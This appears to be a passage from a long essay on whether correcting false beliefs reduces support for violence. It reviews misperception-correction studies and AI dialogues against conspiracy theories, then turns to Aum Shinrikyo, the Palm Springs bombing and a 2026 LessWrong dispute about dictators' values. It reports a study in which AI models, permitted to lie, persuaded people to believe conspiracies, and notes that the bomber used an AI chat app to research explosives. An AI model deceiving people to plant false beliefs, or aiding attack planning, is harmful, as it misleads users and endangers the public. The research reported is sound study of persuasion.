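Mendota's staff changed how boys behaved without necessarily correcting anything they believed. Other researchers find people with a false belief that could make violence seem reasonable, tell them the truth, and measure what they think afterwards. These experiments are the closest thing to actually running the correction test, and they use large groups instead of one man like Martin.

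Most of this work concerns two kinds of mistaken belief. American partisans overestimate how much the other party's supporters favour violence. Many people also believe conspiracy theories, in which a powerful group secretly plots against everyone else. Either belief could convince someone that they have to attack first.

### Telling partisans what their rivals think

In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) studied 4,741 Americans before and after the 2020 presidential election and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They first asked Democrats and Republicans how much they supported violence against the other party, and how they thought the other party's average member would answer. The guesses were 245% to 442% too high. If the true level had been 10 on a 100-point scale, people would have guessed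 between 35 and 54. Both parties overestimated by about the same amount.

In two further experiments, the researchers showed randomly chosen participants the true figure beside their own guess and gave the others no new information. The corrected group's support for violence was 34% lower in the first experiment, and their willingness to take part in it was 44% lower in the second. The researchers contacted participants in the second experiment again about a month later and still found a significant difference between the groups. As Mernyk and colleagues expected, the correction had the most effect on people whose guesses had been furthest from the truth.

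Fear might make a Democrat's opinion of violence depend on what Republicans think. Druckman (2022), in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, explains that people usually support political violence as protection or retaliation, so each side has reason to stay peaceful only while it expects the other to. The militia leader reasons the same way, as did many players in the first-strike games. The players' fear was partly justified, though, while the partisans' fear was greatly exaggerated.

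Conformity is another possible explanation. Someone who learns that very few opponents approve of violence may conclude that hardly anyone does, and not want to be the exception. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes experiments in which You and Lee corrected people's overestimates of how much members of their own party hated the other side. Support for violence fell there too. Fear of opponents doesn't easily explain that result, because the correction was about people's own party. On either explanation, some of the support for violence depended on a false belief, but people motivated by fear would need to hear different facts from those motivated by conformity.

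The correction in Mernyk and colleagues' experiments didn't reduce people's dislike of their opponents, and that dislike had no clear connection with support for violence. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people can lose a reason to attack their opponents while still hating them, and a false belief about opponents is presumably easier to change than hatred.

About two thirds of the support for violence remained after the correction. As with Martin, this isn't necessarily intrinsic malice, since some people may have doubted the figures or had another grievance. The average drop could also mean either that everyone became a third less supportive or that a third of the supporters changed their minds completely. Some of the support may never have existed. Druckman mentions critics who think the usual survey questions exaggerate it, because inattentive people answer carelessly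 and "violence" could mean many things.

### Twenty-five treatments

A much larger test came from the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a competition to find ways of reducing partisan hostility and support for violence. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and their colleagues report in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* that they chose 25 of the 252 proposals they received, with the help of an expert panel, and tested them on 32,059 Americans recruited online.

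Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced dislike of the other party, but only five reduced support for violence. The most effective reduced it by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. People who received no treatment averaged only 10.8, so this small change was a fall of about a quarter. The more impressive-sounding percentages from Mernyk and colleagues may also describe small changes near the bottom of the scale.

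Corrections were among the treatments that worked. One was a video in which Democrats and Republicans learn that the other side is less extreme about immigration than they had assumed. People also became less supportive of violence after watching a 2020 campaign advertisement in which both candidates for governor of Utah promised to accept the election result.

Some corrections did much less. Voelkel and colleagues told one group that their opponents wouldn't welcome disasters that helped them win an election, such as large numbers of Covid deaths. Another group read that peaceful protest has historically worked better than violence. Neither was among the five successful treatments. Perhaps most people who support violence do so for reasons other than thinking it works, or perhaps one news article didn't convince them that it doesn't.

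### Failures and successes elsewhere

Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, are much more sceptical. They surveyed 9,810 people repeatedly and found that each person's view of the other party changed a lot between surveys. They argue that such weakly held views are unlikely to cause much hostility, and that ordinary fluctuations would outweigh the effects of most corrections within a month. They also combined 67 statistical tests from earlier studies and judged the evidence that corrections work to be weak. Their own experiments, with 2,846 people, found no consistent effect on support for violence.

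One reply is that someone whose estimate of their opponents' violence goes up and down may still overestimate it every time, and each overestimate could frighten them. The new experiments also corrected beliefs about the other party's demographics, policies and support for undemocratic practices, so they didn't exactly replicate the experiments that told people how few opponents favour violence. And an effect as small as those Voelkel and colleagues found would be easy to miss with a tenth as many participants. But an effect that takes tens of thousands of participants to detect reliably probably won't prevent much violence.

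In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, Druckman (2023) tested 1,384 partisans with the correction that Mernyk and colleagues had used, but gave some of them a reason to doubt it. These participants either read that polls are unreliable or saw contrary information about the other party. Druckman reports that the correction had no effect under these conditions. Outside an experiment, corrections nearly always face such competition, since politicians gain from making their opponents look dangerous. A violent group would presumably work even harder to discredit reassuring news about its enemies.

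Better evidence comes from a more violent conflict, the one between Israelis and Palestinians. According to *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict*, an earlier study found that the vast majority of Jews and Arabs surveyed opposed violence between their groups, and that each group underestimated the other's opposition. When researchers told Jewish and Arab citizens how widely the other group opposed violence, the citizens' own opposition grew. Survey figures could reassure them even though they had far more reason than most Americans to fear an attack. But most of them already opposed violence, so the experiment mainly strengthened the opposition of a peaceful majority.

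Correcting false beliefs about opponents probably reduces some people's stated support for violence, but the effect is small and competing claims can cancel it.

### How an AI dialogue answers a conspiracy believer

People often believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons. One person may think that NASA staged the moon landings because the flag ripples in the film, and another because the photographs show no stars. Explaining camera exposure would answer only the second. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had failed because they offered every believer the same rebuttal. Many psychologists thought instead that facts can't change these beliefs, because people hold them to satisfy a need for control, certainty or a sense of being special.

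To test this, Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's language models from late 2023, in the following way:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing, and then the particular evidence or events that had led them to believe it.
2. The AI condensed the theory into a single sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The main analysis left out anyone who gave a rating below 50.
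3. The researchers gave the AI the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to persuade them that the theory was wrong. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.
4. The two exchanged messages for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Each time, the AI could respond to whatever the participant had just written, often at a length of several hundred words.
5. Participants rated the same sentence again.

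A randomly chosen control group had similar conversations about something harmless, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This let the researchers separate the effect of the argument from the effects of chatting to an AI and answering the same question twice.

### How far the beliefs changed

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who had argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. When the researchers asked again after ten days and after two months, average belief had hardly changed. The AI also reduced belief in well-known political theories, such as the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election.

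People also became slightly less confident in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't mentioned. Their confidence in the other theories they had believed beforehand fell by about 9 points, compared with 3 in the control group. Perhaps they had learned to be more suspicious of this kind of story, or perhaps their belief in one theory had supported their belief in another.

People changed less when the theory was central to their view of the world. Even so, those who gave it the highest importance rating lowered their confidence by about 6 points more than similar people in the control group. That is less than half the average effect in that experiment's first version. So psychological needs may make people harder to persuade, but not impossible to persuade.

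In 2026, *Science*, which published the study, warned readers about errors in its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and that a mistake in merging files had added extra rows to the public dataset. The figures above come from the original article and may change slightly, but the main finding looks sound. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 people, which still showed a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

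### Which part of the conversation works

In these dialogues, a person receives evidence, a patient hearing and a polite reply at the same time, from a machine with no obvious political side. If most of the effect comes from the patience, the experiment shows less about false beliefs than it seems to.

Later experiments mostly suggest that people change their minds because of the evidence. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most versions. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* had 955 participants. According to its full title, the dialogues work even when people think the AI is human, so people probably don't change their minds only because they regard a machine as neutral.

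Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI fact-checking on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. One version was tailored to the information participants had given, and another also took account of their values. The two worked about equally well, and both worked better than a bare statement that the claim was wrong. The people most convinced of fraud changed the most. This suggests that believers want an answer to their own evidence, and that a speaker can provide one without sharing or flattering their values.

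The election study tested a belief that may have motivated real violence. Voelkel and colleagues note that more than a thousand people attacked the Capitol to overturn the result of that election. Anyone who honestly believed that fraud had decided it might have thought they were defending democracy. But the experiment measured confidence in the fraud claim, and someone could lose that confidence and still want the losing candidate in power.

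### Whether hatred falls too

A conspiracy theory about a group may cause someone's hatred of that group or may only be an excuse for it. If it is an excuse, refuting it should not reduce the hatred, and the person will look for a new accusation, as Martin might.

ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that conversations with an AI that stuck to the facts durably reduced belief in these theories and made participants more favourable towards Jews. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and supported the study, considers this an especially difficult case because people have told such stories for centuries, the stories can be bound up with religious or ethnic identity, and prejudice may be what makes them believable in the first place.

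The second result matters more for malicious preferences. If the theories had been only an excuse for hostility, people should have felt the same about Jews after they stopped believing the theories. Some of their hostility therefore seems to have depended on false beliefs. But the conversation might also have improved their feelings in another way, such as by describing Jews as ordinary people, and warmer feelings on a questionnaire don't show that someone has given up a wish to hurt others. It would be useful to know which participants changed, because a person with a vague suspicion of Jewish bankers and a committed neo-Nazi could believe the same theory but might respond very differently to losing it.

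The result also differs from that of Mernyk and colleagues, whose correction reduced support for violence but not dislike. This may be because their correction addressed only a narrow belief about what opponents would do. An antisemitic conspiracy theory is an accusation about what Jews are like, so disproving it removes a reason to dislike them as well as a reason to fear them.

### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

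Costello and colleagues paid a professional fact-checker to examine 128 of the AI's claims from the original dialogues, who rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants had named conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the AI didn't significantly reduce their belief in them. Because there were so few of these participants, this is weak evidence that their beliefs persisted because they were true.

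Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this protection in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They told an AI to argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, and allowed the AI to lie. Across several leading models, the AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

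Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. Arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the very large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the effect of the misleading conversation. Participants also wrote a mock social media post. Arguments against the conspiracy improved these posts considerably, but arguments for it made little difference, apparently because some people who had begun to believe a theory still didn't want to repeat it.

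When the researchers then told the AI to use only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting conspiracies. One powerful model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them in the first place. So an AI restricted to the truth can still reduce false beliefs, but it loses much of its ability to create them. Someone who wants to spread a false belief, however, won't add the restriction. In their 2024 article, Costello and colleagues had already worried that a model free to invent evidence might be more persuasive than a careful one.

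People can't rely on their own trust to tell true evidence from false. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to verify what it told them made them more sceptical. This bears on whether AI persuasion is manipulative, because a person who receives several hundred words of true evidence in an eight-minute conversation could check it but probably won't, and he would feel much the same if the evidence were false.

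A persuasive AI could therefore be dangerous as well as helpful for someone like Martin. A forged letter convinced him of the raid, but a chatbot that patiently answered each of his doubts could have done the same. His malice would still depend on a false belief, which a truthful AI might be able to correct later if he hadn't already acted on it.

### From survey volunteers to dangerous people

None of these experiments selected people because they were planning an attack. Most participants were volunteers who answer online surveys, often for money, and they agreed to read or discuss whatever the researchers gave them. Costello and colleagues left open whether their dialogues would work on people who belong to conspiracy groups or attend their events. They also doubted that many committed believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. People planning violence may be even less willing to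 consult an AI adviser.

The experiments suggest that dangerous people would be harder to persuade. The AI had more effect on participants who trusted institutions and AI, and less on those who considered the conspiracy very important. Someone preparing to kill for a theory presumably thinks it important and doesn't trust the institutions he blames. But the researchers estimated that even people with minimal trust in AI lowered their confidence by around 10 points, so distrust alone doesn't make someone impossible to persuade. The most certain election deniers also changed their views the most, which suggests that certainty doesn't always make a belief harder to change.

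A smaller change in belief might also fail to change what someone does. Suppose the militia leader is 90% sure that the people across the river will attack, and an AI brings him down to 70%. That is a large effect by the standards of these experiments. But if he still thinks there is a 70% chance that his family will be murdered, he may decide to strike first anyway. To stop him, a correction would have to bring his belief below the level at which killing seems worthwhile to him, and that level is likely to be lower the more he hates them.

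Low support for violence also makes changes in the average hard to interpret. When most people in a survey give answers close to zero, the average can fall because mildly supportive people become slightly less supportive, even if the few strong supporters, who are the ones that matter, don't change. Separate figures for people who began with strong support would be most useful, though even these would include some people who were joking or not paying attention.

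It is also hard to say how many strong supporters of political violence there are, because the answer depends so much on how the question is asked. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that 35.6% of Americans thought violence was usually or always justified to achieve at least one of 20 political aims. Yet in an October 2020 survey that More in Common describes in *From Our Archives*, 96% of Democrats and 97% of Republicans rejected physically attacking opponents even if their candidate said the election had been stolen. The 2025 survey also found a small rise since the previous year in the share who thought violence justified, but few changes in willingness to commit it.

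Stated intentions may not predict conduct. Someone who has just read that almost nobody supports violence can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, and loses nothing by giving it. Mernyk and colleagues found that the difference lasted a month, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but they were still comparing questionnaire answers. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, people said they would be more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the conspiracy, or to argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in its favour didn't fall significantly, perhaps because so few had intended to go.

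Experiments on people with power would be more informative than another survey of volunteers. In *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices*, Druckman, Kang and colleagues tested a correction on elected politicians. As the title indicates, it made them less supportive of undemocratic practices. Legislators have more opportunity than most people to act on their opinions, and more reason to have thought about them, but this study too measured what they supported rather than how they voted.

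These corrections also worked partly because the truth was reassuring. Rival partisans were much less violent than people feared, and the conspirators didn't exist. But in a civil war, a militia leader may be right that his neighbours are arming, and an honest adviser would have to tell him so. If he had been underestimating the danger, the truth could make him more eager to attack.

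## Aum Shinrikyo and the Palm Springs clinic bombing

Two attacks give some evidence about what leads someone from approving of violence to committing it, which surveys can't show. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, after its leader had taught that killing people could save their souls. In 2025 a man who thought that nobody should be born bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Both Aum and the bomber had a theory that death is good for the person who dies. Aum's theory depended on claims about what happens after death, while the bomber's depended mainly on a moral claim about suffering.

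### Aum's doctrine of beneficial killing

Shoko Asahara founded Aum in the 1980s, drawing on Buddhism, Hinduism and prophecies about the end of the world. In March 1995 his followers released poison gas on the Tokyo subway. According to *Aum Shinrikyo*, a profile by the Council on Foreign Relations, the attack killed twelve people and about six thousand sought medical attention.

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in *Destroying the World to Save It*, used his access to former members to study how Aum justified killing. The central idea was *poa*, a Buddhist term that Asahara twisted to mean killing people so that they would have a better rebirth. Apologetics Index (1996), a reference site on religious movements, quotes Lifton's name for this: "altruistic murder". The reasoning went roughly like this:

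1. What people do in this life determines how they are reborn.
2. Aum will save humanity, so opposing Aum is evil, and its opponents do more evil the longer they live.
3. An advanced spiritual teacher can give someone a better rebirth by ending their life.
4. Asahara is such a teacher.
5. So killing an opponent on Asahara's orders does the opponent a favour.

A member who sincerely accepted all of this wanted the victim dead for the victim's own good. His preference still counts as malicious, but it depended on several false beliefs. If he stopped believing that Asahara had special powers, he would no longer think he was permitted to kill. But nobody can check a dead person's next life, so a critic had no evidence as decisive as the proof that Martin's letter was a forgery.

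Asahara's prophecies of war were easier to check against events. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, in 1987 he began talking about a possible end of the world, but thought that Aum could prevent it by bringing enough people to enlightenment. He became gloomier after he and other leaders failed to win seats in parliament, and later preached that members had a duty to hasten Armageddon. Lifton told the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that many groups expect the end of the world, but that Aum was different because it tried to cause it. Aum wanted to cleanse the world by destroying it, to make way for a purer people.

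Some Aum members seem to have liked the idea of destruction before they heard any argument for it. Shinichi Hosoi, a former member, told the novelist Haruki Murakami that he had always thought the world was unfair and might as well be destroyed, and that he was happy to read in Aum's books that the world was evil. Refuting Aum's prophecy might not have removed the resentment that made it attractive to someone like Hosoi.

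### Obedience and the police investigation

Sakurai, writing about the attackers' trials, reports that members acted from both delusion and fear of Asahara. Asahara had been beating reluctant disciples, including his wife, since about 1988. The most committed members had also left their families to live in the movement, so they had few people to turn to if they began to doubt him. A member who privately stopped believing in *poa* might still have obeyed him.

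Most of Aum's members had no part in the violence. *Aum Shinrikyo*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the membership at over four thousand at the time of the attack and describes an inner group that acted without the others' knowledge. So the teachings alone didn't turn people into killers. Asahara also had to choose the attackers, give them orders and keep the plan secret.

The subway attack also had a practical purpose. Police suspected Aum of an earlier gas attack in the city of Matsumoto, and Sakurai says that Aum meant the attacks of 1995 to obstruct the investigation. The leaders were right that the police suspected them, so telling them the truth would not have removed this motive. In this respect they were like the heir who correctly expects to profit from his uncle's death. The doctrine of *poa* also fits the subway attack badly, because it concerned people who opposed Aum, and most of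 the commuters probably had not. The leaders seem to have chosen the attack for worldly reasons and used the doctrine to make it acceptable.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the weapons programmes that preceded the attack and the many difficulties Aum had with them, based partly on interviews with former leaders and letters from them. The leaders kept going despite these difficulties, so a passing cruel impulse is an unlikely explanation, but their persistence could have come from faith, ambition or fear. They were also explaining themselves years later and had reasons to blame Asahara.

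### Whether Asahara believed it

Asahara may have believed his own teaching that killing helps the victim, or he may have invented it to excuse things he wanted to do anyway. The timing is suspicious because the doctrine, called *poa*, was convenient for a leader whose movement was turning violent. The World Religions and Spirituality Project dates it to about September 1988, when the beatings of disciples began. In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was working against the movement, along with his wife and baby son.

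A convenient belief can still be sincere, since people are good at convincing themselves of whatever excuses them. Asahara and his closest followers also spent heavily on weapons for the war he had predicted, which makes sense if he expected it. But if he was trying to derail a police investigation, he presumably expected courts and prisons to still exist the following year.

Asahara changed his prophecies when events disappointed him. At first he said Aum would prevent the catastrophe, and later that it had a duty to bring it about. This is a little like Martin finding a new grievance whenever he loses an old one. It would suggest that Asahara's beliefs weren't the source of his aims, although sincere believers also revise prophecies that fail.

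Asahara can no longer settle the question himself. A court sentenced him in 2004 and Japan executed him in 2018, according to EBSCO's *Aum Shinrikyo (religious movement)*. He probably believed much of his religion and changed it whenever it got in his way. If so, refuting *poa* would have done little to stop him, because he could have produced another doctrine. It might have done more to stop his followers. Lifton thought that ending the world was mainly Asahara's idea, which the others then embraced, and many of them had no reason to kill anyone until Asahara gave them one. A doctrine can therefore cause violence among followers even when its inventor uses it as an excuse.

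### Leaving Aum

Leaving Aum was hard even for members who took no part in the violence. In the Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo's power of persuasion*, three people who help others leave, one of them a former member who joined in 1987, describe how difficult members find it to distance themselves from the group even after deciding to go. After the group had removed Asahara as leader, its former spokesman Fumihiro Joyu said he still approved of Asahara's spiritual practices, although he later led a splinter group. His remark suggests that members can reject a leader's authority and still keep much of what he taught. The main successor, Aleph, is still active, and an article on the Cult Education Institute website says that Asahara's son now calls himself its "second-generation guru".

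A member who has doubts may care more about whether the leader is lying to him than about whether the doctrine is true, and honest information could help him find out. But even if he has lost his faith, he may stay unless he has somewhere else to live and new friends, which information can't easily give him.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and wrecked the building. The clinic was closed at the time and stored its embryos elsewhere. NBC Palm Springs' *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Owner Reflects on Forgiveness* (2026) reported that the owner had offered to pay for Bartkus's funeral because he saw Bartkus's father as a fellow victim.

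The FBI treated the Palm Springs bombing as terrorism. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises an affidavit that attributes the attack to Bartkus's belief that people should not be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

Bartkus left a website and a half-hour recording, which his father told reporters was authentic. According to The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025), he called himself a "pro-mortalist" and thought death should come sooner rather than later, preferably peacefully, to prevent suffering. He hoped all life on Earth would eventually end. He also gave a more personal explanation: "I'm angry that I exist".

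His circumstances suggest despair as well as conviction. The Long Beach Post found a section of the website in which he explained what had put him "over the edge". His best friend, who seems to have shared his views, had died in April, and they had agreed that if one died, the other would probably soon follow. Good Morning America reports that on 5 May an account linked to him mentioned a failed suicide attempt. He also wrote that he had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable relationships and impulsive behaviour. His father, who hadn't seen him for ten years, said his son had burned down the family's house when he was nine.

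But his friend's death can't be the whole explanation, because prosecutors say Bartkus was already experimenting with explosives in January and February. The death may have led him to carry out a plan he might otherwise never have acted on.

### The case against his associate

In June 2025, police arrested Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, and prosecutors accused him of supplying Bartkus with chemicals. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports, citing court papers, that the two men met in online forums about the belief that having children is wrong. Park had apparently posted in one such forum for nearly a decade, and relatives said he had made pro-mortalist remarks since high school. In March he posted that he was looking for people nearby for protests or other events, but nobody replied publicly.

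Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* (2025) reports that Park died in custody on 24 June. No court tested the allegations against him. If they are true, he held these views for many years before he helped anyone act on them, so something else must explain the timing. Meeting Bartkus is an obvious possibility.

Prosecutors also say that Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosives. He was therefore willing to ask an AI how to carry out an attack, but he might not have asked one whether he should.

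### The argument that life is not worth starting

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to have children. Its best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. Liszt (2026), in *The Most Disliked Argument in Philosophy*, stresses that Benatar means this to apply to everyone, not only to people with unusually bad lives. His main argument compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never does:

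| | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| The person exists | Present, which is bad | Present, which is good |
| The person never exists | Absent, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

The important entry is at the bottom right. Benatar thinks missing out on pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out, and a person who never exists can't miss anything. Yet he thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, however pleasant the life would have been.

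An opponent can accept every fact about how much people suffer and still reject Benatar's argument. She might say that if the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, then the absence of pleasure is bad even when nobody exists to miss it. Or she might say that neither absence matters if nobody exists. No experiment could show who is right, so Benatar's view isn't a plain factual error like believing in a raid that nobody has planned.

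Some other arguments for antinatalism rely partly on facts. Häyry and Sukenick discuss four: that the quality of life is poor, that any child might have an intolerable life, that nobody can consent to being born, and Benatar's asymmetry. They find none convincing, though they criticise the pressure on people to have children. Evidence that most people are glad to be alive might weaken the first argument, but it wouldn't affect the one about consent, which Bartkus repeated in his recording.

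### From antinatalism to violence

Most people who hold these or related views reject violence. Brian Levin, founder of a research centre on extremism, said that the antinatalist movement "specifically condemns violence" (quoted in ASIS International's *Explosion Rocks California IVF Clinic in Apparent Extremist Attack*). A person can think that starting a life is wrong without thinking that ending one is right, because someone who already exists has plans and attachments to lose and usually wants to keep living. Eulogies for Everyone's *Two Ways of Wanting the Future to Be Empty* (2026) argues that antinatalism differs from the wish for human extinction, since antinatalism in its most defensible form concerns only the act of creating someone.

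Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, goes further and holds that it would be good if all conscious life ended. Even this doesn't commit anyone to violence. The online personality who did most to popularise it condemned the bombing, and a large efilist forum banned violent speech. But Pozzoli notes in *Murder of the Universe?* (2025) that the forum's moderators may have wanted to comply with the platform's rules, and that several prominent efilists have excused or encouraged violence.

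Writers disagree about whether pro-mortalism allows imposing death on others. Pozzoli describes it as the view that it is desirable to stop existing, and says it opposes harming others. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, thinks pro-mortalists want death to come sooner whether or not people choose it. Bartkus used "pro-mortalism" and "efilism" interchangeably, so we can't tell from the label which view he held.

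An honest adviser could have pointed out weaknesses in Bartkus's argument without having to refute Benatar. If it is wrong to bring people into the world without their consent, it is hard to see why he could blow up a street without the consent of the people on it. The bombing also conflicted with his own view that death should preferably be peaceful. And it prevented few births, if any, since it destroyed no embryos. He might not have listened, though, since Pozzoli says that Bartkus invented objections in his recording just to dismiss them, and called his opponents stupid.

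### Belief as cause or excuse

Attackers' statements about their motives are weak evidence, because a belief may cause a wish to harm people or only excuse one that was already there. Bartkus said that he wanted "to get people's attention", and Pozzoli argues that he was trying to establish himself as a serious terrorist by copying the question-and-answer format of earlier killers' manifestos on his website and imitating monologues attributed to the Sandy Hook school shooter in his recording. If so, he would have presented himself as driven by ideas even if he was mostly driven by grief.

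Levin thinks Bartkus was a suicidal young man who used a distorted version of an obscure philosophy to justify his death, whereas the affidavit puts the philosophy first. The official description of Bartkus as having "nihilistic ideations" doesn't help to decide between them. A former FBI profiler told FEDagent's *FBI* that the phrase covers despair and loneliness as well as theories about the end of the world. Baumgartner adds that efilism isn't nihilism, because it claims that ending suffering is a moral duty.

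The distinction also matters for other recent attacks. ISD's *Recent US perpetrators indicate shift in extremist landscape, rise in nihilistic violence* (2026) describes attackers who express contempt for humanity but have no recognisable ideology. Such people may have no doctrine to correct and no organisation to become disillusioned with.

Bartkus's antinatalist beliefs and his despair probably both contributed to the bombing. Most antinatalists never attack anyone, and neither do most people who lose a friend or feel suicidal, so neither explanation is enough by itself. His beliefs explain why he chose a fertility clinic, which he regarded as a symbol of everything he opposed. If someone had talked him out of them, he might have spared the clinic but still killed himself. He might also have gone on believing that nobody should be born, without acting on it, if someone had helped him with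 his despair.

One way to tell whether a belief causes violence or only excuses it is to see whether it ever stops its holder from doing something he wants to do. Aum's doctrine singled out the group's opponents, but the group still attacked commuters. Bartkus's principles about consent and peaceful death didn't stop him from setting off a bomb near strangers. His father told the Long Beach Post that his son never wanted to hurt anyone, and guessed that he had spent the hours before the explosion making sure nobody else would die. If so, his principles restrained him a little, though the bomb still injured four people.

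## The 2026 dispute over what dictators and fanatics would want on reflection

A dictator has an army, which gives him far more power than Asahara had with a few thousand followers or Bartkus had with a car. Some people who write about AI worry that a dictator may eventually control a system that could give him almost anything he wants. How bad that would be depends partly on what he would want once he had nothing to fear and could learn whatever he liked. In 2026 people argued about this online, with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, as their main example. They were in effect asking how many real rulers would resemble Gibbard's Caligula under those conditions.

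Preference idealisation means working out what someone would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. The best-known version is "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for a very powerful AI. Yudkowsky meant it mainly as a way of combining the wishes of all humanity, but people in this dispute also use the term for what a single person would want on reflection.

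### Habryka's case for optimism

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started the dispute with *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He thinks Putin is a bad man who has done terrible things, but that a future shaped by Putin's idealised preferences would probably be good, and far better than an empty universe.

Habryka argues that we should expect people to exaggerate how evil hostile leaders are, since people in nearly every country think that such leaders are evil and their own are just. He adds that people tend to assume that someone who is evil in one way is evil in every way. He accepts that dictators are worse than average, but he thinks that getting to the top of an autocracy mostly takes skill, so dictators stand out more for competence than for malice. If he had to rank everyone on a single scale of evil, he would put Putin at about the 90th percentile.

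Habryka then explains much of what dictators do by their circumstances. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off, crush his rivals and keep everyone else down, whatever he would prefer. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. Putin probably does enjoy admiration, but people can admire him without suffering. On this view, most of a dictator's malice is instrumental. It needn't rest on a mistake, since his rivals may really be plotting against him, so learning the truth wouldn't by itself change what he wants, though being completely safe might.

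A ruler could also cause suffering through carelessness, as people do in factory farming. Habryka thinks this would become rare, because the most efficient way to make meat would be to grow fat and muscle cells by themselves, without a cow that can feel pain. He expects the same of artificial minds built for a single purpose.

Revenge is harder to dismiss. A ruler who hates a man, Bob, might torture him forever. Habryka agrees this would be very bad, but it would be one man's suffering in a universe with room for trillions of happy people. To outweigh their happiness, the ruler would have to create new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob, and Habryka thinks hardly anyone would want this after reflection. He suspects that those who would are fanatics, and that fanatics think too rigidly to get and keep power.

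Habryka says he isn't relying on moral realism. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up with values very unlike ours however wise they became, and he allows that people might diverge too. He claims that lasting cruelty is rare, so one conceivable Caligula doesn't refute him. When commenters pressed him, he said he was over 90% confident about Putin, and put the chance that Putin actively wants to torture people at about 3%. These are one man's guesses, and he says he wrote the post quickly.

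### Power, safety and cruelty

Some replies question whether competence and cruelty are as separate as Habryka's argument requires. One commenter pointed out that a dictator's main skill is stopping other people from organising against him. Stalin prevented a coup through his paranoia, but it would be odd to count that paranoia only as competence.

The argument continued on LessWrong in May, where someone suggested that kind people miss chances for power because they won't hurt anyone to get it. Another participant replied that baseball players have to run, but loving running doesn't necessarily make them better players, because they also need to bat and pitch. Similarly, a politician may have to hurt people, but one who enjoys it will probably make unnecessary enemies. The analogy seems right about sadism, but it applies less well to callousness, which is useful at nearly every stage of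 gaining power.

Habryka's explanation also implies that rulers should become gentler as they become more secure. One commenter claimed that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea instead became more brutal once nobody could check them. In the May discussion, someone who had looked at hereditary rulers under little pressure judged that about half were fairly good and that the rest mostly neglected ordinary people in favour of friends at court. Neither account is a careful study. Stalin also may never have felt secure, however secure he was, so his later brutality could still have come from fear. But the examples give little support to the idea that safety alone makes rulers kind.

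### Enjoying other people's fear

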